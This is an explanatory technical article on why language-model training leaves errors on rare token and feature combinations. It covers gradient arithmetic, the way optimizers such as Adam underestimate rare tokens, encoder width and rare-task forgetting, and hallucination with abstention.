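# Why errors on rare input combinations survive the training of language models

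## How training corrects errors, and what counts as a rare coincidence

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it by running vast amounts of writing through it and adjusting it wherever its predictions go wrong. This corrects frequent mistakes very well, but it is less effective on mistakes that the model makes only in a rare coincidence. A rare coincidence is a combination of inputs that seldom or never appears in training, even if each input is common, such as a familiar surname with a particular date of birth, or an ordinary word inside an odd file format. Errors on such combinations can last through training and into everyday use. The reasons vary, but understanding any of them requires knowing how training measures an error and uses that measurement to change the network.

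### Loss, gradient and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program scores these probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. This loss, measured in nats, is zero if the probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and about 3 if it was one twentieth. An error that adds 3 nats therefore cuts the right token's probability to about a twentieth of what it would otherwise have been. Pretraining minimizes the average loss over the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is the same as fitting a probability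 model by maximum likelihood.

The program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its internal activity. The gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that would most reduce the loss on the examples just seen. Computing it over the whole training text before every change would take far too long, so the program draws a small sample of text (a minibatch), averages the gradient over its tokens, changes the weights slightly and draws the next sample.

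*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) reduces this to a case simple enough to work out by hand. The model has only one adjustable number per token, so it predicts each token with the same probability whatever the context. The pull on a token's number is the token's share of the minibatch minus the probability the model gave it. If the token makes up 20 of 1,000 tokens and the model gave it 1 percent, the pull is 0.01 upward, and it vanishes once the prediction reaches 2 percent. Averaged over many minibatches, plain gradient descent with a fixed step settles where the predicted probability equals the true frequency. The objective itself therefore doesn't make the model ignore rare events. Errors on them depend on how quickly the weights reach that point and what pulls them elsewhere in the meantime.

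A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its internal activity. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes one feature for Chinese text and another that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Some features are active on a large share of tokens and others on hardly any. Two features coincide when both are active at once.

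### Frequency times size

The average loss is a sum over all possible inputs $x$, in which each input's own loss $\ell(x)$ counts in proportion to its frequency $p(x)$:

$$L = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad \nabla L = \sum_x p(x)\,\nabla \ell(x).$$

The second formula follows from the first because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. It shows that an error's effect on the weight update is its frequency times its size.

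At the network's output, an error's severity can only slightly offset its rarity, because each occurrence has a limited effect on training. The gradient on the correct token's score has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability the model gave that token. This is 0.5 for an error of 0.69 nats, 0.95 for an error of 3 nats, and never more than 1. An error a thousand times rarer than a moderate one therefore contributes less total gradient at the output, however severe it is.

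A larger minibatch doesn't strengthen the correction either. If an input makes up a millionth of the text and a minibatch holds 16,384 tokens, the input turns up in about one minibatch in 60. A larger minibatch contains it more often but averages its gradient with those of more tokens, so its expected contribution to the average gradient stays the same.

Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, works out the consequences exactly for a much simpler learner, a linear model trained on one fresh example at a time. The model has two independent features, one present in half of all examples and the other in a fraction $q$ of them. With a step size of 1 and no rescaling of the features, each update multiplies the expected error on the common feature by 0.75 and the expected error on the rare feature by $1 - q(1-q)$. When $q$ is one in 10,000, the expected error halves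 in fewer than three updates for the common feature and in about 6,900 for the rare one.

In the same model, the average loss is a poor way to detect errors on the rare feature, because an error that spoils every prediction on examples with that feature barely changes the average. The squared error on the rare feature has a weight of $q(1-q)/2$ in the average over all examples. In the average over only the examples where the feature is present, its weight is $(1-q)^2/2$, which for the same $q$ is about 10,000 times as much.

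### Counting coincidences

If two features are each active once in 1,000 tokens, independently of each other, they coincide once in $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$ tokens. If mishandling the combination raises the model's loss on that token by 3 nats, the error adds 3 × 0.000001 = 0.000003 nats to the average loss.

That is a tiny number. When the Anthropic researchers deleted the least effective 70 percent of the connections in an expanded version of their small model, the loss rose by 0.01 nats, which they treat as a small increase. It would take more than 3,000 separate coincidence errors of the kind just described to add up to as much. If a change to the weights removed the error completely but raised the loss on every other token by 0.00001 nats, the average loss would rise, so training would push the weights away from that change.

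Each additional feature makes the combination a thousand times rarer. The table shows the arithmetic for a trillion tokens of training text and, for comparison, 100 trillion tokens of use.

| Features that coincide | Frequency | Added to average loss by a 3-nat error | Meetings in a trillion training tokens | Meetings in 100 trillion tokens of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.000003 nats | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
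| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.000000003 nats | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000000000003 nats | 1 | 100 |

The table's training column shows that a model meets a two-feature coincidence a million times. In Larsson's linear model, after a run long enough to contain $n$ rare examples on average, roughly $e^{-n}$ of the expected initial error is left (again with a step size of 1). That is 37 percent after one example and under 1 percent after five. If a language model learned like that, it would correct the errors on every two-feature and three-feature coincidence in the table, and only those on four-feature coincidences would survive. Language models are very different from a two-feature linear model, because an enormous number of inputs affect the same weights, many of them in different directions. Still, the calculation suggests that a weak gradient alone explains errors on four-feature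 coincidences better than errors on two-feature ones, which probably have another cause if they survive a million corrections.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Features that belong to the same subject occur together far more often than the product of their frequencies predicts, while others seem to occur together less often. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Transformer Circuits Thread reports many connections between two features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Independent features with a frequency of one in 1,000 should have been active together at least a few times in that much text, so these features are either rarer than that or occur together less often than independent features would. The product rule gives an order of magnitude for a hypothetical pair, but for a real pair it can be much too low or much too high.

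Errors on rare coincidences matter because language models process so much text. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. By October, Google's interface for outside developers was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). If our two features occur together once in a million tokens, that is about 32,000 times a minute. These counts include text that people send in as well as text that the models write, and an error of 3 nats will not always cause a visible mistake. But if only one in a hundred of these cases does, this single pair of features still causes 320 visible mistakes a minute.

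The last column of the table shows the usage of one actual model. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that the model passed 100 trillion tokens less than three weeks after its launch. If the features are as frequent in use as in training, a coincidence that occurs once in a trillion tokens of training text would occur about 100 times in those weeks.

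### Rare inputs and absent ones

Many combinations never occur in the training data. An input that is rare but present gets few corrections, whereas an absent one gets none, because its $p(x)$ in the training data is zero and its term drops out of the gradient. Whatever the model does with an absent input is a by-product of what it learned from other inputs.

Even a few corrections can have some effect. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn rare tokens substantially later than common ones, as the frequency-times-size argument predicts. But *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of how well models handle rare words, finds that accuracy on words that occur exactly once in training is clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance, though well below the accuracy for frequent words. A single weight update may be enough to learn something about a word, or the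 model may infer the meaning from pieces of the word that it has seen elsewhere. The benchmark's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Training on other inputs can greatly help correct errors on a rare one. *Leviathan* (2026) introduces a model design in which tokens with neighboring index numbers share part of their gradient, whereas a standard model looks up each token in a table of separate entries. For tokens that occurred one to nine times, the sharing lowered the loss by 0.68 nats in a model with 400 million parameters and by 1.65 nats in one with 1.2 billion. Very frequent tokens gained almost nothing, since their own occurrences already provided enough corrections.

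Training can correct errors on a combination absent from the training text only through what the model learns from other inputs. Absent combinations are so common that a model that failed on all of them would be useless. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that a substantial share of the sequences of four or more words in several sets of test questions did not occur verbatim in an open model's training text.

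Experimenters can use image generators to test when learning some combinations is enough to get others right, because they can control exactly which combinations the models see. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes training on about 15,000 images of colored shapes, with some pairings of color and shape held back. The models drew the held-back pairings correctly every time in each set-up where a shape had appeared in six or more combinations on average. In one comparison, raising the share of pairings in the training set from 25 to 75 percent increased accuracy on the held-back ones from 38.4 to 100 percent. The models did worse on held-back pairings of size and shape. The same size value covers a different number of pixels depending on the shape, so what a model learns from one shape applies less well to another.

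Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found that small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, could handle one kind of case missing from their training data but not another. The researchers made long training problems by joining short ones and their answers. In the addition task, they removed every sum in which a carry crossed the join, because the joined answer would have been wrong. The model still solved such sums in tests, possibly because it had seen many carries at other positions and applied the same operation at the join. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 produces a run of six 1s, but the joined answer gives only four, so the researchers removed cases like this too. This time, the remaining training examples didn't make up for the missing ones. Accuracy fell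 steeply for runs across the join and approached zero once such a run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. Overall accuracy on the task stayed high, so the failure wasn't visible in the average.

### Hallucination, abstention and four explanations

Some combinations missing from the training data can't be inferred from any amount of other text. A person's name and every calendar date may appear often in the data, but if no document connects the person to their birthday, there is no pattern from which to work it out. The model then often produces a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In their 2026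 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of an investment fund, all of which are wrong. In both cases, the models could have abstained, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context.

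Researchers have given four explanations for why errors on rare combinations last. First, a rare input contributes too little to the gradient for training to correct the error in the time available. Second, a network can benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions (superposition), and the benefit outweighs the interference this causes between features that seldom occur together. In support of this explanation, *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicted from the geometry of a model's features which combined commands the model would get wrong. Third, the training data may contain a fact once or never, and no pattern from which a model could infer it. Fourth, most tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so developers who select models by their scores end up selecting models that guess.

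These explanations are often grouped together. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the loss of rare knowledge in training, the proposed repairs and the shortcomings of current tests under one heading. This is reasonable for a survey, and a single wrong answer seldom reveals which explanation applies. The letters PGGB may occur too seldom in training, their pieces may activate features that interfere with one another, or the right expansion may be missing from the data. In each case, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" favors making up an answer. But a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Repeating the documents that mention PGGB would strengthen a weak gradient, but it would not help a model learn a birthday that no document contains.

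## Rare tokens and how optimizers treat them

The weak-gradient explanation is easiest to test on single tokens that rarely appear in the training text. Researchers can count exactly how often such a token occurs and compare that frequency with the probability the model gives it, although a single token isn't a combination of inputs. They can also swap the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and see whether the model predicts rare tokens better or worse.

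### How many updates a rare token gets

Every token in the vocabulary has an input embedding, a list of numbers that the network looks up whenever it reads that token. If a token is absent from a minibatch, the loss doesn't depend on its embedding, so the gradient on that embedding is exactly zero. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare token receives a nonzero gradient. The researchers split about 120 million tokens of text from the WikiText-103 collection with the tokenizer of Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Only 65,569 of these appeared in the text. After removing 28 special markers, blanks and punctuation tokens, the researchers sorted the rest by frequency into ten bins of about 6,554 tokens each. Tokens in the rarest bin occur once or twice in the text, and those in the most common bin occur at least 1,856 times.

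They then applied these frequencies to a training run of 200 billion tokens:

| Occurrences in WikiText-103 | Share of all tokens | Expected occurrences in 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000083 | 1,660 |
| 4 | 0.000000033 | 6,640 |
| 10 | 0.000000083 | 16,600 |
| about 1 million | 0.0083 | 1.66 billion |

Jaiswal and colleagues call the last column the expected number of updates, and put the gap in gradient signal between the rarest and the most common tokens at about a million to one. The gap in the number of updates is smaller. With 16,384 tokens in each minibatch, the whole run has about 12.2 million steps, so the most common token gets about 7,000 times as many updates as the rarest. But each update to the most common token combines gradients from about 136 occurrences. If those gradients point in unrelated directions, the squared size of their sum is about 136 times that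 of a single occurrence, which brings the gap in total squared gradient back to roughly a million to one. The frequencies come from one collection of text, so the same tokens could be much more or less common in another training set.

Even so, 1,660 occurrences is a lot, given that five were enough to remove more than 99 percent of the expected initial error in Larsson's linear model. If the embeddings of rare tokens are still poorly trained after that many, the small number of updates is probably not the only reason.

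There are signs that rare tokens are poorly trained. In a model with a billion parameters, Jaiswal and colleagues found that rare tokens had shorter embeddings than common ones, and that during training the embeddings of rare tokens shrank while those of common tokens grew. Weight decay, a common training technique, may contribute to this because it shrinks weights slightly at every step, whether or not the token has appeared. The embedding of a token that appears once every 7,000 steps would be shrunk 7,000 times between occurrences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Pinto and colleagues that weight decay disproportionately affects low-frequency tokens, and that this effect isn't visible in the average training loss.

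As a fix, *TIDE* proposes extra lookup tables that feed each token's identity into every layer, so that one occurrence of a token trains several embeddings. Eight such tables lowered the loss by 0.70 nats on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.07 nats on the most common tenth. This difference is what one would expect if rare tokens received too little gradient. But the tables also add parameters, and the rarest tokens had more room to improve because their loss started at about 7.8 nats, compared with about 2.8 for the most common.

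### Small pushes down and large pushes up

A token that is absent from a minibatch still gets a gradient at the output. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one token's probability means lowering others, so every training step affects every score. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient for a rare token into two parts. The "softmax background", which is proportional to the probability the model gives the token, pushes the token's score down at every step. "Label hits" push it up, but only when the token is the correct answer somewhere in the minibatch.

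Suppose a minibatch has 1,000 tokens and a certain token appears once in every 100 minibatches. Its frequency is one in 100,000, or 0.00001. Suppose the model predicts it with exactly this probability. In 99 of the 100 minibatches the token is absent, and its score gets a downward push of 0.00001. In the remaining one, the token's share is 0.001, so its score gets an upward push of 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099. The 99 downward pushes also add up to 0.00099.

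Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies each gradient by the same learning rate and adds the results. Here the results cancel, so the predicted probability settles at the true frequency.

Sign descent is a simpler rule that moves every weight by a fixed step in the direction of the push, however large or small the push is. In the example, the score takes 99 steps down and one step up, a net fall of 98 steps in every 100 minibatches, although the prediction was correct. If each step is 0.001, the score falls by 0.98 over 1,000 minibatches. If the softmax total didn't change, that would reduce the token's probability to about 38 percent of its original value. Under SGD, the downward steps shrink as the probability falls, but sign descent keeps them the same size, so the score keeps falling.

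*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* uses a model with one adjustable number per token and proves that the optimizer underestimates every token that appears in fewer than half of the minibatches. At each step, the number for an absent token moves down by one step size, and the number for a present token moves up by at most one. If a token appears in 40 of 100 minibatches, its number therefore falls by at least 20 step sizes. With minibatches of 16,384 tokens, a token appears in fewer than half of them if its frequency is below about one in 24,000.

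Part of the fall has no effect, because most other scores fall too and softmax gives the same output when all scores shift equally. The rest changes the probabilities. In a simulation with 5,000 tokens, 99 percent of those below the dividing line ended with a probability less than 1 percent of their true frequency, and none of those above it did.

### Where rare tokens settle under Adam

Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

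$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2.$$

Adam then changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (It also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training.) $\beta_2$ determines how far back the average of squares reaches, roughly 20 steps at 0.95 and 1,000 steps at 0.999.

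For a rare token, $v$ is largest just after the token has appeared. In the earlier example, the upward push is 99 times as large as each downward one. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and, for simplicity, no averaging of the gradient itself, it raises the score by only about 4.5 learning rates, because its own square enters $v$ before the division. A larger push would hardly have helped, since it would also have enlarged the divisor. The next downward push lowers the score by just 0.05 learning rates because $v$ is still large, but $v$ then shrinks, and the 99th downward push lowers it by 0.5. The downward moves add up to almost 20 learning rates, so the score falls by about 15 learning rates overall, even though the prediction was right.

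Unlike under sign descent, the fall comes to an end. The lower the probability, the smaller the downward pushes are relative to what the last appearance left in $v$. In this example the token settles at about 22 percent of its true frequency. A smaller learning rate wouldn't change that, because it scales the upward and downward moves alike. For long gaps, the paper gives the ratio of the settled probability $p^*$ to the true frequency $q$ as

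$$\frac{p^*}{q} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of steps between appearances multiplied by $1-\beta_2$. The ratio is 97.5 percent when $\kappa$ is 0.1, 77 percent when it is 1, and 3 percent when it is 10.

The formula assumes that the token arrives at regular intervals, but real words arrive irregularly. The shortfall grows with random arrivals because an unusually long gap adds more to it than a short one removes. Near $\kappa = 5$, where the formula gives 22 percent, simulated tokens ended at about 3 percent.

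A larger minibatch reduces the bias by leaving fewer steps between a token's appearances, without increasing the token's expected share of the gradient. The frequency-times-size argument does not account for this effect. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 4,096 tokens per minibatch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about one in 80,000. With a million tokens per minibatch, it exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 20 million, or about six occurrences in WikiText-103. Roughly a fifth of the different tokens in that collection are this rare, though together they make up less than 0.1 percent of the text. The problem is probably more widespread in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, where minibatches are often small.

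*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* also tests the prediction in a small language model trained on an artificial language whose true probabilities are known. The table compares versions of this model. Rare tokens are those expected to appear less than once in 20 minibatches. The last column shows how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, with zero for a perfect match.

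| Optimizer | Average probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency | Distance from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 87% | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 84% | 0.124 |

AMSGrad divides by the largest value that $v$ has reached, and Coupled Adam shares one average of squares across the vocabulary, so in both methods the divisor doesn't shrink while a token is absent. SGD has no bias of this kind, so its 80 percent reflects unfinished training. Differences of that size in the other rows therefore mean little, but the 7 percent is far outside that range. The bias can't explain the whole last column, because Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ treated rare tokens about correctly and still fitted the language less well than AMSGrad.

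The downward drift helps with tokens that never occur. Half of this model's vocabulary was unused, and Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ gave those tokens far lower, more accurate probabilities than SGD did. Nobody has yet established how large the bias on rare tokens is in a full-size language model.

### Why Adam still learns rare words faster

An earlier result seems to contradict this. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 and sorted the words it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each with about a tenth of the data. The loss on the rarest groups barely fell with SGD, while Adam reduced the loss in every group.

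They attribute this to SGD using a single learning rate for all weights. In a simplified problem where each word has its own weight, the highest rate that keeps training stable on the most common word removes only 0.1 percent of the remaining error per step for a word a thousand times rarer. Adam and sign descent divide out the size of the gradient, which also removes the effect of the word's frequency. For another simple case, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on a word falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time) under gradient descent, but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) extends the analysis to a model in which softmax links the words.

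These results are compatible with the bias. Kunstner and colleagues measured how fast the training loss falls on predictions where a rare token is the right answer, whereas the bias concerns the final probability a model gives a rare token, averaged over all contexts. A model can quickly learn to predict a rare token where it belongs and still give it too little probability overall.

Some of their experiments also rule out the bias. In one, they added about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to a set of images of handwritten digits. They made the new images by stamping a barcode into the corner of existing ones. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam learned both old and new. Every step used the whole dataset, so no class was ever absent and Adam's divisor could not shrink between a class's appearances.

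*Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (Kim, 2026) shows that one rare, large gradient stays in Adam's divisor for many steps and can slow progress throughout. In Larsson's linear model, scaling up a rare feature made the model learn it faster but also made its coefficient noisier, so scaling helped only when the feature carried enough of the signal.

### How much of the gap comes from rare words

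SGD's slow progress on rare words can probably be sped up by making larger learning rates stable. Glentis and colleagues found that Adam's effective learning rates were 100 to 10,000 times those of SGD, and that SGD diverged when they tried to raise its rate to match. One reason was that frequent tokens have by far the largest gradients in the output layer and become unstable there first. They capped the gradient for each token in that layer and the size of the update in every layer, which let SGD tolerate a learning rate of 300 instead of 0.5. In a model with a billion parameters, the final validation loss was 3.95 with ordinary SGD, 2.60 with the caps and 2.51 with Adam. Rare tokens presumably benefited from the larger steps, but the comparison covers only the overall loss.

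Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, also closed the gap, but by using smaller minibatches on the same amount of training text, which gives SGD more steps. With small minibatches, SGD matched Adam, and in one run with a billion parameters it did better. Word frequencies were as uneven as before, so they can't produce the gap alone. Small minibatches may also be why SGD did better in the artificial language, where each minibatch had only 256 examples.

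Uneven token frequencies aren't necessary for Adam to outperform SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the human genome, with a vocabulary of five symbols and nearly equal frequencies for the four main ones. SGD still ended with a loss about 11 percent higher than Adam's. On ordinary text, using Adam for the output layer alone and SGD everywhere else closed 69 percent of the gap between the two optimizers. Gradients depend most visibly on token frequency in the output layer, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the layer's other distinctive properties.

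Muon, a newer optimizer, acts on whole weight matrices and gives every independent direction in an update the same size, so that frequent items can't dominate the update. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon and Adam both did well on items that were frequent in training, but Muon did better on rare ones. However, developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings and the output layer, so a model trained with Muon can still underestimate rare tokens there.

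Rare tokens therefore only partly support the weak-gradient explanation. Frequency determines how often a token gets a correction and how much it adds to the average gradient, but the optimizer determines how far the weights move in response. In the artificial language, changing $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 raised the average probability of rare tokens from 7 to 94 percent of their frequency, with the same training data. An error on a rare token therefore doesn't prove that the data contained too few examples of it.

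## Rare tasks that small models learn and forget

A task here is a type of problem with a single rule, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. While a rare token has its own row in the embedding table, which mostly stays the same when the model trains on text without that token, a rare task relies on weights that many other tasks also use. Training on those other tasks can undo what the model learned from one example of the rare task before the next example arrives. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that a team from Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions found this "update-and-forget" loop in small models, while larger models kept enough of each example to build on it.

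### Thirty-two tasks that share one encoder

The team started with a linear network simple enough to analyze exactly. It has to learn 32 regression tasks, each of which is to predict some numbers from 1,024 random ones. In most runs the frequency of the $k$-th most common task is proportional to $1/k^2$, so the most common task makes up about 62 percent of the examples and the rarest about 0.06 percent. Each task depends on a different part of the input, so getting one right never requires getting another wrong.

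An encoder shared by all the tasks compresses the 1,024 numbers into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the network's width. Each task has its own decoder, which turns the $N$ numbers into a prediction. The tasks compete only for room in the encoder.

Several features contribute to each task's answers. Suppose task $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$, and its feature $j$ accounts for a share $\lambda_{k,j}$ of the variance in the answers. If the encoder keeps this feature, the decoder can read it exactly. If not, the squared error on the task rises by $\lambda_{k,j}$, and the average loss over all tasks rises by

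$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}.$$

The team calls this product the feature's utility. An encoder of width $N$ has room for $N$ independent directions, so the average loss is lowest when it keeps the $N$ features with the largest utilities. The remaining loss is the sum of the other features' utilities. A linear network can't lower this loss by blending several features into one direction, though a nonlinear one sometimes can by letting features overlap.

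Suppose a common task makes up 90 percent of the examples and a rare one makes up 10 percent. The common task has three features that explain 60, 30 and 10 percent of its variance, with utilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The rare task has two features that explain 80 and 20 percent, with utilities of 0.08 and 0.02. A network of width 3 learns only the common task, because even the least important common feature has a higher utility than the most important rare one. At width 4, it also learns most of the rare task. If a single feature explained the whole rare task, its utility would be 0.10, and a network of width 3 would learn it instead of the third common feature. A simple rare task can therefore displace the less important features of a common one, as the team saw in simulations with tasks of unequal complexity.

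Utility is again frequency times size, but here it determines what the network ends up storing, not how fast it learns. More training therefore doesn't help. When the team extended runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the network still did about as badly on the tasks that had not fitted into the encoder as if it had always predicted the average answer. In Larsson's linear model, by contrast, any error on a rare feature disappears given enough examples, because no other feature needs the same weight. The team also ran a test in which each of the 32 tasks had only one feature. The ranking rule then predicts that a network of width $N$ learns exactly the $N$ most common tasks, and the results matched this to within the spacing of the widths tested.

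### How wide is wide enough

Suppose common features fill the encoder, and training turns one of its directions through an angle $\theta$ toward a rare feature. The encoder gives up a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of a common feature with utility $\mu$ and gains the same fraction of the rare feature, which has utility $u_r$. The loss changes by

$$\Delta L = (\mu - u_r)\sin^2\theta.$$

Replacing a common feature with a rare one lowers the loss only if the rare one has more utility. The common feature with the lowest utility is the easiest to replace, so the critical width for a rare feature is the smallest $N$ at which the $N$-th common feature has no more utility than the rare one.

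Suppose the common features have utilities of $1/i^2$, where $i$ is their rank. A rare feature with utility 0.001 then ranks just behind the first 31 of them, since $1/31^2$ is 0.00104, so a model needs a width of 32 to learn it. A feature with utility 0.00001 is a hundred times less useful and needs a width of 317, about ten times as much.

This exchange rate depends heavily on how steeply the utilities fall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, cite an estimate that the frequencies of the skills learned by Pythia, an open language model, fall with rank to the power 1.24. If utilities fell at that rate too, the widths would be much larger:

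| Utility of the common feature ranked $i$ | Width needed for a utility of 0.001 | Width needed for a utility of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/i^2$ | 32 | 317 |
| $1/i^{1.24}$ | 263 | about 10,800 |
| $1/i$ | 1,000 | 100,000 |

These show why it may take a very large increase in scale to remove the last rare errors if nothing else changes. They aren't predictions for real models, in which a dimension can serve more than one feature.

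### What happens between two examples

The ranking only describes where training ends up. A network with one neuron and two tasks that need perpendicular directions shows how a narrow network loses a rare task during training. The neuron points almost exactly in the common task's direction, and a rare example turns it slightly toward the rare task's direction. Each common example then shrinks that angle by a factor of $1 - 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.01, about 13 percent of the turn is left after 100 common examples, and practically nothing after 1,280. If the network has two neurons, each can specialize in one task, and the rare task survives.

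A wide network also protects rare features because its common tasks stop producing large gradients. With squared errors, a task that the network already solves hardly changes the weights. The team proved that the gradient from the common tasks has a size of at most

$$2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta},$$

where $\mu_1$ is the largest common utility and $\delta$ is the total utility of whatever the encoder hasn't yet captured from the common tasks. With utilities of $1/i^2$, a network of width 10 that has learned the top ten features still has a $\delta$ of about 0.095, which gives a limit of 0.62. At width 1,000, $\delta$ is about 0.001 and the limit is 0.063.

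That is only an upper limit. A narrow network that has converged also has an average gradient of zero from the common tasks, however much of them it has failed to learn. But that gradient is no longer zero once a rare example moves the encoder away from that point, because the encoder then loses part of a more useful feature.

The team tested this by changing when the rare task appeared while keeping its total number of examples the same. They withheld it for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. After the longest gap, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in this batch came from the rare task. If only frequency mattered, the length of the gap would make no difference.

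It made a difference at every width tested, from 32 to 256, but a much larger one in narrow networks. These learned some of the rare task at each injection and forgot almost all of it before the next. Wide networks retained enough for the next injection to add to. The common tasks were hardly affected.

The optimizer may account for some of the damage from long gaps. The team used a version of Adam, which limits how far a single batch can move the weights, so 400 examples in one batch probably have much less effect than 400 spread over many. But networks of every width used the same optimizer, so it doesn't easily explain why the narrow ones forgot tasks that the wide ones could still perform.

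### Planting rare tasks in OLMo

For a more realistic test, the team trained OLMo models, whose code and training data are public, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models had roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The team added examples of two artificial tasks to the text at set frequencies, from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches.

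Both tasks use 100 tokens (words or word pieces) chosen at random, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The team kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of training, so that a model could get those right only by learning the rule.

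With 10 to 100 comparison examples in each batch of about 4.2 million tokens, model size made little difference to the eventual result. Larger models needed less text, but models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task by the time they reached the same loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task stopped falling, one size after another, while their loss on ordinary text kept improving. Larger models also did better for the same amount of computation, so they weren't ahead merely because each of their training steps used more computation.

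Modular addition was harder than comparison. Only the larger models learned it well enough to solve new pairs, and only when examples were frequent. According to The Decoder, the team's charts for both tasks show success almost exclusively in large models at high frequencies. To compare how models of different sizes represented the tasks, the team used one comparison example per 420,000 tokens but one addition example per 128, presumably because few models would have learned addition at the lower frequency. The greater difficulty of addition fits the ranking rule, since addition relies on several features while comparison can rely on one. In a model that had learned comparison, the team found a single direction in the internal activity that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another example, the model's answer changed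 as predicted 96 percent of the time.

Timing mattered here too. One example in every batch gives the same total as 100 examples in every hundredth batch, but the models ended with a higher loss when the gaps between examples were long. Short gaps made almost no difference.

The team then measured how ordinary text affected the comparison task during training, using the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. They used cosine similarity to compare the direction of each gradient with the direction that would most improve the task. A value of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

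| Model | Whole batch, when it contained the task | Ordinary text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | swung widely from batch to batch | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | close to 0 |
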